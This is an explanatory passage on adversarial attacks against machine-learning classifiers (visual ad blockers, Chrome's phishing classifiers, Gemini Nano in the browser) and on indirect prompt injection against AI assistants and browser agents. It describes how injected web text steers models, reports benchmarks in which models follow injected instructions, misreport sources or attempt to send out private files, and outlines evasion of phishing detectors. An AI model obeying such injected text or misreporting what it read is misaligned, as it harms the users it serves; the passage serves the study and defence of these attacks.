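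Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training on handwritten digits. It reduced their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Crawford and colleagues, an ordinary classifier labelled 94.1 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.7 percent when attacked at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier labelled 87.8 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and 61.6 percent under the same attack.

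This is a large improvement but not a guarantee, because the inner search is approximate and a better search may find changes that training missed. Protection also weakens quickly when changes are larger than those seen in training. When Crawford and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, the defended classifier's score fell to 14.2 percent, and at 32/255 it fell to 1.4 percent.

Adversarial training also requires much more computation than ordinary training. Each step of the search takes about as much as an ordinary training step, so a three-step search roughly quadruples the total. The trained classifier still runs as fast as an undefended one, which is useful for an extension that has to check every image on a page.

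### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a particular picture. Certificates are easy to produce for the linear classifier above. Changes of up to 0.01 per pixel can lower an advertisement's score by at most 1.0, so an advertisement that scores 3 keeps its label under any such change, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

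For a deep network, software can calculate the range of values each layer could produce if the input varied within the limit, using the ranges from the layer before. The chosen label is certified if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score for any other label. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, and the excess builds up from layer to layer, so the proof often fails even for pictures whose label no attack within the limit could change. Exact calculations avoid this but quickly become impractical as networks grow.

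A method that works with larger networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, that label cannot change as long as the attacker's δ is shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that is a change of less than 0.006 per pixel. Since the software has to estimate p from a sample, the guarantee also has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

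Smoothing needs thousands of classifications for each certificate, which would be slow on an ordinary laptop, and the noise makes pictures harder to classify. A valid certificate shows only that the label is stable, so the label can still be wrong. The proof also does not apply to other types of change, such as moving or resizing the picture.

### The cost in accuracy

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks. Its website says that after more than 3,000 papers it is still unclear which defences work and which only seem to. RobustBench accepts classifiers with certificates but mostly measures how well defences resist actual attacks.

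The ranking does not show how accurate an undefended classifier would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for all 186 classifiers in the ranking. The table gives the most robust classifier on each of three test sets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Test set and budget | Most robust model, ordinary images | Same model, attacked images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
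|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These were the ranking's best results in July 2026, although its newest classifier dates from 2024. On ImageNet, the most robust classifier still gets nearly four pictures in ten wrong under attacks limited to 4/255, including pictures it gets wrong without an attack.

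The last column somewhat overstates how much defenses reduce accuracy, because the best undefended classifiers often have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared ImageNet classifiers of the same design, the defended ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap has narrowed over time. The average accuracy of defended ImageNet classifiers on ordinary pictures rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those from 2024.

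A classifier's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers from the ranking on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One classifier got 48.4 percent right under a single gradient-based attack but 42.4 percent under AutoAttack.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If fragile patterns help to predict labels, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a classifier that ignores them loses useful information. But they also describe an artificial task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training fails to find it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early work, adversarial training reduced the error rate on unaltered handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Recognizing digits is an easy task, however,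 and no classifier in the ranking is as accurate on photographs as the best undefended one.

Ad blocker users would notice the loss of accuracy every day, as missed advertisements and wrongly hidden pictures, but would benefit only when someone attacks.

### Defending the image input of a multimodal model

Most multimodal models pass a picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into numbers the language model can use. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA, an open model of this design, under white-box attack. LLaVA answered 54.6 percent of questions correctly on ordinary pictures and none correctly under the strongest attack tested at 8/255. Its average caption score, which measures similarity to human-written captions, fell from 100.3 to 1.1.

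Adversarial training of this ordinary model lowered its accuracy on questions about unaltered pictures to 36.5 percent and left its accuracy under attack at zero. Replacing the encoder with one that had been adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions worked much better. The new model answered 51.9 percent of questions correctly on unaltered pictures and 25.9 percent under attack. Adversarial training of the rest of the model then raised accuracy under attack to 30.2 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 49.4 percent. A robust encoder trained only on ImageNet helped much less, giving 10.1 percent under attack, so the type of training data seems to matter as well as the method.

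Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture before the ordinary model saw it. The noise raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary pictures, even when the attacker knew about the noise and allowed for it. The worked example suggests a reason. An attack depends on thousands of small changes all pushing the same way, while random changes largely cancel out. But the defence had no certificate, and it did not protect against an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and adapted the attack to the defence.

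## Ad blockers and other models that run in the browser

Visual ad blockers run in the browser, so an attacker can have full knowledge of the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues studied this case and, as far as they knew, were the first to use adversarial examples on a real web-security problem.

Ordinary ad blockers rely on lists of rules about web addresses and markup, the code that structures a page. Publishers can get round a rule by changing the code. Facebook, for example, kept rearranging the markup behind its "Sponsored" label so that the ad blocker uBlock Origin would not find the word, without changing what visitors saw. Recognising advertisements by their appearance seemed to avoid this problem, because a publisher that changed how its advertisements looked would risk putting off visitors or breaking the rules on labelling them.

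### How a visual ad blocker works

A visual ad blocker splits the page into pieces, runs a classifier on each piece and hides whatever the classifier labels as an advertisement. The main choice for its developer is how large the pieces should be.

Ad-Highlighter, a research extension, examines single elements of the page. It searches the images listed in the markup for the AdChoices logo, a small mark that many advertising networks put on their advertisements, and hides the surrounding frame when it finds one. However, an image in the markup may differ from what appears on the screen. Some sites store several logos in one file and display only part of that file, which is enough to make Ad-Highlighter's detection fail.

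Percival, a modified version of the Chromium browser, classifies each image as the browser draws it, so tricks in the markup no longer help ads evade detection. Tramèr and colleagues call this design frame-based, a term they also use for ad blockers that take a picture of each embedded frame. Sentinel, the Adblock Plus project, processes a screenshot of the whole page. It uses an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognises, so it needs no separate step to split the page.

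Only the last two designs avoid the contest over markup, but they depend more on classifying pixels, which an attacker can alter.

### The tests on ten news sites

Tramèr and colleagues took their test material from ten of the most visited news sites. They collected 864 small images, 41 of which were AdChoices logos, and pictures of 59 frames, 39 of which held advertisements. They also took two screenshots of each site, which together showed 30 fully visible advertisements.

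The researchers tested seven classifiers. Three look for the AdChoices logo in single images. Average hashing compares a coarse pattern of light and dark with a stored copy, SIFT compares distinctive points such as corners, and optical character recognition (OCR) reads the word "AdChoices". Three others classify frames. The seventh processes whole pages, and the researchers trained it themselves because Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel's network. To keep the test fair, the people who built this detector did not communicate with those who designed the attacks on it.

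| Classifier | Works on | Ads or logos missed | Harmless items flagged | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | Elements | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | 100% |
| SIFT | Elements | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | 100% |
| OCR | Elements | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | 100% |
| Logo detector | Frames | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| General ad classifier | Frames | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Percival's classifier | Frames | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | 100% |
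| Sentinel-like detector | Whole pages | 6 of 30 | 2 in 20 screenshots | 95–100% |

The middle columns give errors on unaltered material, which can't be used to rank the classifiers because they had different tasks. If an attack succeeds on all 30 advertisements in a test, the true success rate could still be as low as about 90 percent. The samples are small enough for this uncertainty to matter, but no classifier came close to resisting the attacks.

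The attacks on the frame-based classifiers changed each colour value by at most 2/255 or 4/255, which is no more than the limits used in standard tests. Average hashing is unaffected by such changes, but it failed when the logo's dimensions were slightly different, even though the difference was invisible once the logo was on the advertisement.

### Attacking a page that several parties control

The whole-page detector was harder to attack because the publisher controls only the article, the advertising network controls only the advertisement in its frame, and neither knows exactly what the other will supply. Calculating a new alteration for every combination of page and advertisement would also be impractical.

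Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work on many pages, choosing the one that most lowered the detector's confidence across 200 screenshots of news sites. They then tested it on 20 screenshots that had no sites or advertisements in common with the first set. The change, a nearly transparent pattern laid over the whole page, hid every advertisement from the detector, and any publisher could reuse it.

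They also made changes specifically for the BBC's site, using 180 of its pages, and tested them on another 20. When the publisher altered only a strip of white background below the advertisement, the attack always succeeded. When the advertising network applied one reusable change to all its advertisements on the site, the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time according to the paper's table of results, but 100 percent according to its text.

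The team found it hard to make one change to advertisements that would work on every site, apparently because the detector had learned to rely mainly on page layout. They found that the pixels that most affected its output lay more around the advertisements than in them. This would also explain how a publisher could hide an advertisement from the detector by changing the background beneath it. Layout is another example of the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

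Attackers can exploit false alarms too. Many publishers detect ad blockers by planting a fake advertisement and checking whether it disappears. The team made a plain page footer that set off the detector on 19 of 20 pages. Developers cannot solve the problem by making the classifier more sensitive, because that would make false alarms easier to cause.

### How one user's image hid another user's post

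Facebook users cannot delete each other's posts, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a visual ad blocker could let one user hide another's post from people who use the blocker. In their demonstration, a user called Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture, which appears next to an ordinary post by a user called Tom. The picture causes the blocker's detector to draw a box around Tom's post and label it an advertisement, so the blocker hides it.

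The attack works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to decide where each box goes. Its designers chose this approach because it makes detection faster and more accurate, but it also lets pixels in one place affect the label of something elsewhere. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, since both posts come from Facebook. Jerry needs no special access, because the ad blocker already has permission to change the page. The paper shows that such interference is possible but gives no success rate for this attack.

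Ad-Highlighter had a different weakness. It simulated a click on links marked "Sponsored" to check whether they led to Facebook's advertising policy, so a stranger could post a link that the extension would open in other people's browsers. When the team tried this, Facebook's system for checking outgoing links happened to stop it. This kind of attack is more dangerous against an assistant that can do more than follow links.

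### Why the attacker has the advantage

Tramèr and colleagues write that ad blockers operate in "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". The attacker can download the classifier, study it offline and try alterations until one works. The ad blocker then has to label the result correctly on its first attempt, while the user waits for the page to load.

The time limit rules out some defences. The whole-page detector took 0.65 seconds to process one screenshot on a desktop processor of the time. At that speed, even one thousand of the classifications that randomised smoothing needs would have taken about 11 minutes. OCR was already too slow in ordinary use. It delayed some sites by 14 seconds, and Ad-Highlighter leaves it off by default.

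Hiding the classifier's code would not stop black-box attacks. Using several classifiers at once would not necessarily help, because some logos altered to fool only OCR or only SIFT fooled both. Detecting tampering would not show whether to hide the item, since attackers may want the blocker to miss an ad or to hide something that isn't one.

Programs can read many CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors, yet an ad blocker's classifier can fail to recognize a slightly altered logo. This is because an advertising network can tailor its logo to one known classifier, while the designer of a CAPTCHA does not know which program will try to read it.

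An ad network trying to get past an ad blocker has to keep the advertisement almost unchanged, because it must show what its client paid for and does not want visitors to notice any tampering. Ad blocking is therefore an exception to the common objection that real attackers seldom need adversarial examples this close to the original, because they can use a different input instead.

The study is a limited guide to current products. Its classifiers date from 2019 or earlier, and the whole-page detector was a stand-in for an unreleased one. Better training would probably make evasion harder, but the defended classifiers in RobustBench still make many errors on perturbations of similar size. The study also tested visual classifiers alone, while real ad blockers usually have rule lists as well. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a combined ad blocker has the weaknesses of both methods. This is true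 for false alarms, since an attacker can cause one by triggering either part. But if the blocker hides whatever either part flags, an attacker would have to evade both to get an advertisement through.

### Phishing classifiers in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a trusted one, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. Chrome checks addresses against a list of known phishing pages and also runs a classifier on the user's computer to catch new ones. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined this classifier, which then protected more than a billion users.

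It was a logistic regression model, a simple kind of classifier that adds up weighted evidence. It had 2,130 scoring rules, based on features such as the words on the page and the form of its address. If s is the sum of the contributions from these rules, the phishing score is

score = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

Chrome treated a page as suspicious if its score was at least 0.5, which happens when s is zero or more. A page with s = 1.0, for example, would have a score of 0.73. One of the rules had a weight of −1.27. If the page also matched that rule fully, s would fall to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, so Chrome would treat it as legitimate.

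Google had tried to conceal the features by storing them only as hashes, scrambled values that software cannot directly reverse. Liang and colleagues still recovered 84.8 percent of the rules completely, mostly by hashing likely words and looking for matches. They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all of them evaded the classifier. Chrome sent only suspicious addresses to Google's servers for a closer check, so pages that evaded the local classifier also avoided that check. A classifier that runs only on a server would have given the researchers much less to study.

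Google later added an image classifier to Chrome. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted the 3.05-megabyte classifier from the browser's memory. The classifier shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and gives it 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing.

The team collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier recognised, and altered versions of all 135 evaded it. Altering each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop, and an attacker would need to do this only once, before publishing. In 20 cases the team also had to evade the older logistic regression classifier, which Chrome still used, and the method from 2016 still worked.

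The alterations were sometimes visible. Miao and colleagues showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located changes on 34.0 percent of the altered pages, but they also reported changes on 33.1 percent of the originals. Ordinary users would probably notice fewer alterations because they would not be looking for them.

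Simple defences helped considerably. After the team retrained the classifier on 50 of the 135 altered pages, it recognised all of the other 85. Filtering noise from the screenshots, without retraining, restored detection of 92 of the 135. But the team had made all these pages to fool the original classifier. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would study the improved version and alter pages to fool it.

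Attacks that take less effort have done less harm to the performance of other phishing detectors. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic, low-effort attempts at evasion reduced detectors' performance by 3 to 10 percent, and that the most realistic attempts had no statistically significant effect on some detectors. The researchers who achieved 100 percent rates in the Chrome studies had a copy of the classifier and tailored each page to it. Their results show what a determined attacker can do, but are a poor estimate of how often ordinary phishing pages get through.

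### The language model in Chrome

Chrome now also installs Gemini Nano, the language model behind its built-in summariser, on computers that meet the hardware requirements. Some users noticed in spring 2026 that the browser had begun downloading it automatically (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). The model takes up about 4 gigabytes, and users can turn off on-device AI in Chrome's settings.

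Programmers send requests to the model through a set of commands called the Prompt API. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026) lists the API as available to extensions from Chrome 138 and to web pages from Chrome 148. Google released Chrome 148 on 5 May 2026, according to the security company Mint Security.

*The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from another security company, TrendAI, warns that Chrome installs the model without asking, and that any site with a secure (HTTPS) connection can then run it with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. Google's documentation for developers is broadly consistent with this but adds some conditions. According to the documentation, the download starts when a site or extension first uses the model, and programmers should check beforehand for "user activation", meaning that the user has recently done something such as click. But clicking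 on a page doesn't mean agreeing to a download of several gigabytes, and the documentation mentions no permission prompt. It gives a limit on the length of a conversation but none on the number of requests.

Google blocks a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, from using the model unless the page around it grants access. In a blog post from May 2026, Voss points out that this leaves the decision to the website rather than the user. Voss also reports that there is no rate limit and that a page can detect whether a visitor's computer can run the model, which could help to track people.

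Opera's preview of a similar feature instead lets users control permissions for each site, according to *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026). These permissions can stop an unwanted site from using the computer's processor, but they do not protect against adversarial inputs on a site that has permission, for instance in a comment that the site asks the model to summarise.

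A website that can run the model can send it only text that the site already has, so it cannot use the model to read the user's other tabs. Adversarial inputs become a risk when a site or extension gives the model material written by someone else and then relies on the answer.

Models that run in Chrome have many of the same problems as ad blockers. An attacker can install Chrome and test inputs privately on the same model that other users have. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* states that the browser cannot hide a model's weights or predictions from the person using the computer. It also tells developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input can control all of its output.

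Gemini Nano differs in some ways. With the default settings, it chooses its words partly at random, so an input that works once may fail the next time. Chrome updates the model, which could stop an old attack from working but could also make a developer's earlier safety tests out of date. Google is already testing a replacement through its *Built-in AI Early Preview Program*, which lets developers try Gemma 4 with the same commands. Anyone can download Gemma models, so an attacker would not need to extract the model from Chrome.

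How much an extension's situation resembles an ad blocker's depends on what the extension does with the model. One use Google suggests is a filter that reads news articles and blurs or hides those on topics the user wants to avoid. Like a visual ad blocker, it would have to classify a stranger's content while the user waits, then change the page. Programmers can restrict the model's answer to "true" or "false", but an author who wants to get past the filter only needs the model to give the wrong one. The author can choose the words that the model reads and, because the API also accepts images, could try making small changes to pixels.

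## How text on a web page can redirect an AI assistant

An attacker can get only a wrong label from a news filter that answers only "true" or "false", but an assistant that writes summaries can produce any text, and a browser agent can also click and type. Anyone whose text reaches such a model can try to change what it produces by writing instructions for it, which is called indirect prompt injection.

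### From a comment to an answer

Suppose someone reading a travel blog asks a browser extension's AI assistant whether a mountain path is open. Below the article, a commenter has written a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend a certain guesthouse. When the extension turns the page into text or an image for the model, it includes the comment.

The extension company's server then joins the system prompt, the reader's question and the page into one sequence. Between the parts it inserts markers that give each part a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". The tool role is for material that software has fetched for the model, including web pages. The sequence consists of tokens, and if the page arrives as a screenshot, the numbers from the image encoder take their place among them. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token, given all those so far:

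P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The role markers are tokens too, so they influence the result but cannot restrict it. Training has made the model likely to carry out requests, which is why the assistant answers the reader's question. It may also follow the commenter's sentence and end its answer about the path by recommending the guesthouse. A browser agent may instead reply with a command to open a page or submit a form, which the browser carries out.

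### One channel for data and instructions

Engineers have fixed similar weaknesses before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could control the network. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the problem lasted until the Signaling System 7 standard moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection in a similar way. The programmer writes the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot execute that text as a command.

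In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as NIST's taxonomy does, can mislead developers into expecting a similar fix. A programmer can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because running a command and storing a value are different operations, but a language model has only one operation, predicting the next token.

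A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, adds that distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

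### Why role markers are not enough

The model should recognize from the tool marker around the blog page that the comment is only material to read. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models register such markers. They placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for five different roles and recorded the numbers each model computed internally. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the surrounding markers from those numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

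The team next applied the probe to the users' messages from 200 real conversations, using four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers put these messages inside tool markers, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the words came from a user, and never more than 20 percent that they came from a tool. The phrasing of the text influenced the models' internal state more than the markers did.

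The further a passage was from the start of the sequence, the less it also registered as part of the system prompt, even with system markers added. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long system prompts lose some of their effect.

The probe's readings also predicted whether an attack would succeed. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the request the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the attempts where the request registered least strongly as the user's, and in 70 percent of those where it registered most strongly.

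A probe finds a pattern that accompanies a role, but this does not prove that the model uses that pattern to determine which instructions to follow. The pattern's link with attack success makes such use likely, though the researchers have not tested larger models. In another experiment, most models rejected ordinary injections at least 98 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues think such models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without reliably identifying where the text came from. If so, unfamiliar wording would remain a problem even for models that did well on known attacks.

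### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers try to strengthen the distinction by training models to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order of priority, known as an instruction hierarchy:

system > developer > user > tool

Here the system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message from whoever builds a product on it. The rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the sources in order. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, then

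Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the user asks for an answer in English and an instruction in a page comment is to answer only in French, the model can't do both, so it should ignore the comment. But if the instruction is to recommend a guesthouse, the model can do that and still answer in English. A rule to ignore only those instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones would, if read literally, allow the model to recommend the guesthouse.

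*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which text from a tool may supply information but has no authority to add instructions, even if the model could follow them and still complete the user's task. This matches what most people would expect of a summary, but it requires the model to tell information from instructions, and a simple order of priority does not make that distinction.

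Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy using simple tasks in which a lower-ranked message conflicted with a higher-ranked one. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini. The tasks included some harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything suspicious.

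Training raised the model's score on OpenAI's fixed internal set of prompt injections from 44 to 100 percent. The company also recruited 127 people to attack the models on tasks like those used in training, let them refine their attempts and paid them extra for success. They defeated the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The trained model was therefore harder to attack but still vulnerable, despite its perfect score on the fixed set.

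McCauley and colleagues, from the security company HiddenLayer, compared 32 model configurations. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of tests on average. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's instructions, they followed the user's instructions in only 69.6 percent. They passed 98.3 percent of similar tool tests that contained no injected instructions, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

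Resistance depended on what the injected text was trying to change:

| What the injected text tried to change | Average share of tests in which models resisted |
|---|---|
| Format or language of the answer | 49.8% |
| The user's task, for example by causing a refusal | 66.6% |
| Accuracy or completeness of the answer | 66.7% |
| The details or target of an action | 76.7% |
| Which actions the model took | 77.7% |
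| What information the model disclosed | 80.3% |

Models resisted 94.0 percent of attempts to make them close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4 percent of attempts to make them misreport what a source contained. Developers may have focused on preventing the more dangerous actions, but someone who uses an extension to summarise pages is more exposed to false reporting.

Among the twelve models detailed in the paper's main tables, resistance to injected tool text ranged from 5.4 percent for Qwen 3 235B to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt in 92.7 percent of conflicts with a user but resisted tool text in only 61.2 percent of cases, so a model that follows the developer's rules well won't necessarily resist instructions on a web page. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect result is impressive, but this test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show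 that the model would resist others.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) offers a possible reason why the ranking sometimes fails. In training, the results of a web search or a calculation are usually more reliable than the user's beliefs or the model's own knowledge, so a model may learn to give them too much authority. This explanation is speculative, but the difficulty it identifies is real. To answer the reader's question, the assistant has to believe what the page says about whether the path is open while ignoring the page's instructions.

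### Differences from adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An attacker who injects text into a web page can add whole sentences, whereas one who alters an image to fool a classifier usually keeps the change within a small limit, ε, so that people notice little. The injected text works through its meaning, so the attacker does not need to calculate gradients or have a copy of the model. A certificate that covers changes of up to ε does not protect against injection, because the attacker does not have to stay close to an original page.

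The two kinds of attack can overlap, however. NIST's taxonomy includes attacks that use gradients to find text that steers a language model, and the altered photographs in the study by Nie and colleagues misled models that also read text. A plainly written sentence is still much easier to produce than either gradient-derived text or an altered photograph.

The user carries out a jailbreak but is often the victim of an indirect injection. An indirect injection requires what NIST calls "resource control", meaning control over material that the model will read, whereas a jailbreaker only needs to be able to send the model prompts.

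This difference limits how much training against jailbreaks can help. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon no matter who asks, because the content itself is harmful. But recommending a guesthouse or sending an email is normally harmless, and may be what the user wants. These actions become failures when the instruction comes from a stranger, so the model has to consider the source of a request as well as its content.

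The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the current page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, and found that instructions on the page could affect its answers even when the user could not see them.

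Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attack required less technical skill and money than most earlier attacks on machine learning. The attacker might not have to plan the details, because a model given only a goal could sometimes work out how to pursue it. They foresaw manipulated summaries, stolen data and messages that spread from one email assistant to another. Their demonstrations used systems from early 2023, so they show how the attack works but not how often it succeeds today.

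### The same page in four formats

How the software converts a page can determine whether an injection reaches the model. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, compares four common formats. The table gives the usual effect of each, although individual tools differ.

| Format | What the model receives | What may be missing |
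|---|---|---|
| HTML | The page's source code, including its text | Words inside pictures, and anything a filter removes |
| Markdown | Plain text with simple symbols for headings and links | Comments in the code, hidden form fields and many labels |
| Accessibility tree | The outline of text, buttons and links that browsers provide for screen readers | Comments in the code, and elements that the page hides from screen readers |
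| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Anything the browser does not display |

A model that reads raw HTML can receive comments in the source code that a screenshot leaves out. Words inside a picture appear in a screenshot, but the HTML normally contains only the picture's address and perhaps a description. Text that styling makes invisible often survives conversion to Markdown, as most of Saxton's test instructions did. A screenshot would usually leave out such text but still show the guesthouse comment, which any visitor can see.

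Format can matter even when it preserves all the injected text. Chen and colleagues gave models pages in the three text formats and asked whether they contained an injection. Of the injected pages that GPT-OSS 20B recognised, it recognised 18.49 percent in only one format. The surrounding symbols and the order of the text evidently affect how a model interprets it, so a test that uses one format is a poor guide to a product that uses another.

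These tests do not show how often conversion removes an injection on real websites, because Chen and colleagues kept only pages on which the injection appeared in all four formats. They did this to compare the formats fairly. If the injection was missing from one format, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again.

### Injections on live websites

Researchers made up the examples in most earlier collections of prompt injections. Chen and colleagues instead started with pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent already had a classifier that looked for injections, as well as 25 text patterns that might indicate one. The team took every page the classifier had flagged, about 603,000 in all, and up to 3,000 pages a day that matched a pattern.

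Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidate pages. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each checked every page twice for an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. The 58,036 pages flagged in at least four of the six checks were kept.

58,036 / 1,092,957 ≈ 0.053

This 5.3 percent is a share of pages that had already attracted suspicion. Three models judged the rest, roughly 19 in 20, to be false alarms, but they could see only the pages and not their authors' intentions. The figure does not estimate how common injections are on the web, and the share among ordinary pages could be far lower. The count also omits any injection that both the classifier and the text patterns missed. The paper does not report how many pages the agent read in total, and the pages its users chose would not represent the whole web anyway.

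The team replaced private details on the remaining pages with invented ones and left the injections unchanged. Further checks left 32,187 pages. The team then added 6,488 pages with injections from its earlier BrowseSafe collection, for a total of 38,675, and produced a clean copy of each page for comparison.

News sites and blogs account for 31 percent of the collection, followed by shared documents and forums. In about 86 percent of cases, the injection is in an ordinary paragraph, a user's post, the body of a shared document, or a message such as an email. This suggests that hidden text is only part of the problem, although the collection probably favours visible text because each injection had to appear in all four formats.

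Chen and colleagues sort the injections into 24 types by how they are meant to influence the model. The most common type, with 9,672 pages, is intended to change the role the model adopts. The next, with 8,578 pages, leads the model through several stages. Other types use false policy updates or fake verification requests.

The attackers' goals are less varied. About 43 percent of the injections are meant to trigger an action the user did not authorise, 34 percent to disrupt the task, and 18 percent to extract information. Misinformation accounts for only 3 percent, even though McCauley and colleagues found models especially prone to misreport sources. Attackers may have more to gain from actions, or false claims may be harder for the classifier to detect.

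About 96 percent of the injections contain explicit instructions. Nearly a quarter are written in a language the surrounding page doesn't use, usually English. A person who saw one of these would often find it out of place, but a model that understands both languages can follow it.

Attempts to change the model's role rose from 21.4 percent of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The team had seen 481 combinations of type, position and goal by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, so a product tested only on the earlier attacks would have encountered new combinations within months.

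Most of these injections are weak against current models. In a separate test of seven agents, repeating them word for word achieved the attacker's full goal on at most 4 percent of tasks, but versions that the researchers revised after each failure succeeded far more often.

### Recognising an injection but following it

Chen and colleagues tested whether fifteen models would ignore injections they could identify. Each model first classified a page as safe or hostile, then received the same page in a separate session as part of a user's task. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the tested model's answer or attempted actions followed the injected instructions.

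The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these, or 74.15 percent, the same model had identified the page as hostile in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 percent of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59 percent. By contrast, on 18.95 percent of pages Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, followed an injection that it had failed to recognise.

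The overall figure of 74.15 percent is less surprising given that some models flagged nearly every injected page. Claude Sonnet 5's published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it flagged about 98 percent of them, so it would have recognised almost any injection it followed. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative, because that model flagged about 97 percent of the injected pages but both flagged and followed an injection on only 1.97 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised injections about as well but followed them roughly ten times as often.

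This test counted partial compliance as "following" the injection, such as adopting a tone or format that only the injection requested, even if the user also got a correct answer. It also counted attempted actions, although the tools were simulated and the actions had no effect. The rates therefore don't measure the share of pages on which an attacker would have achieved the full goal, which helps explain why they are so much higher than the rates for the seven agents.

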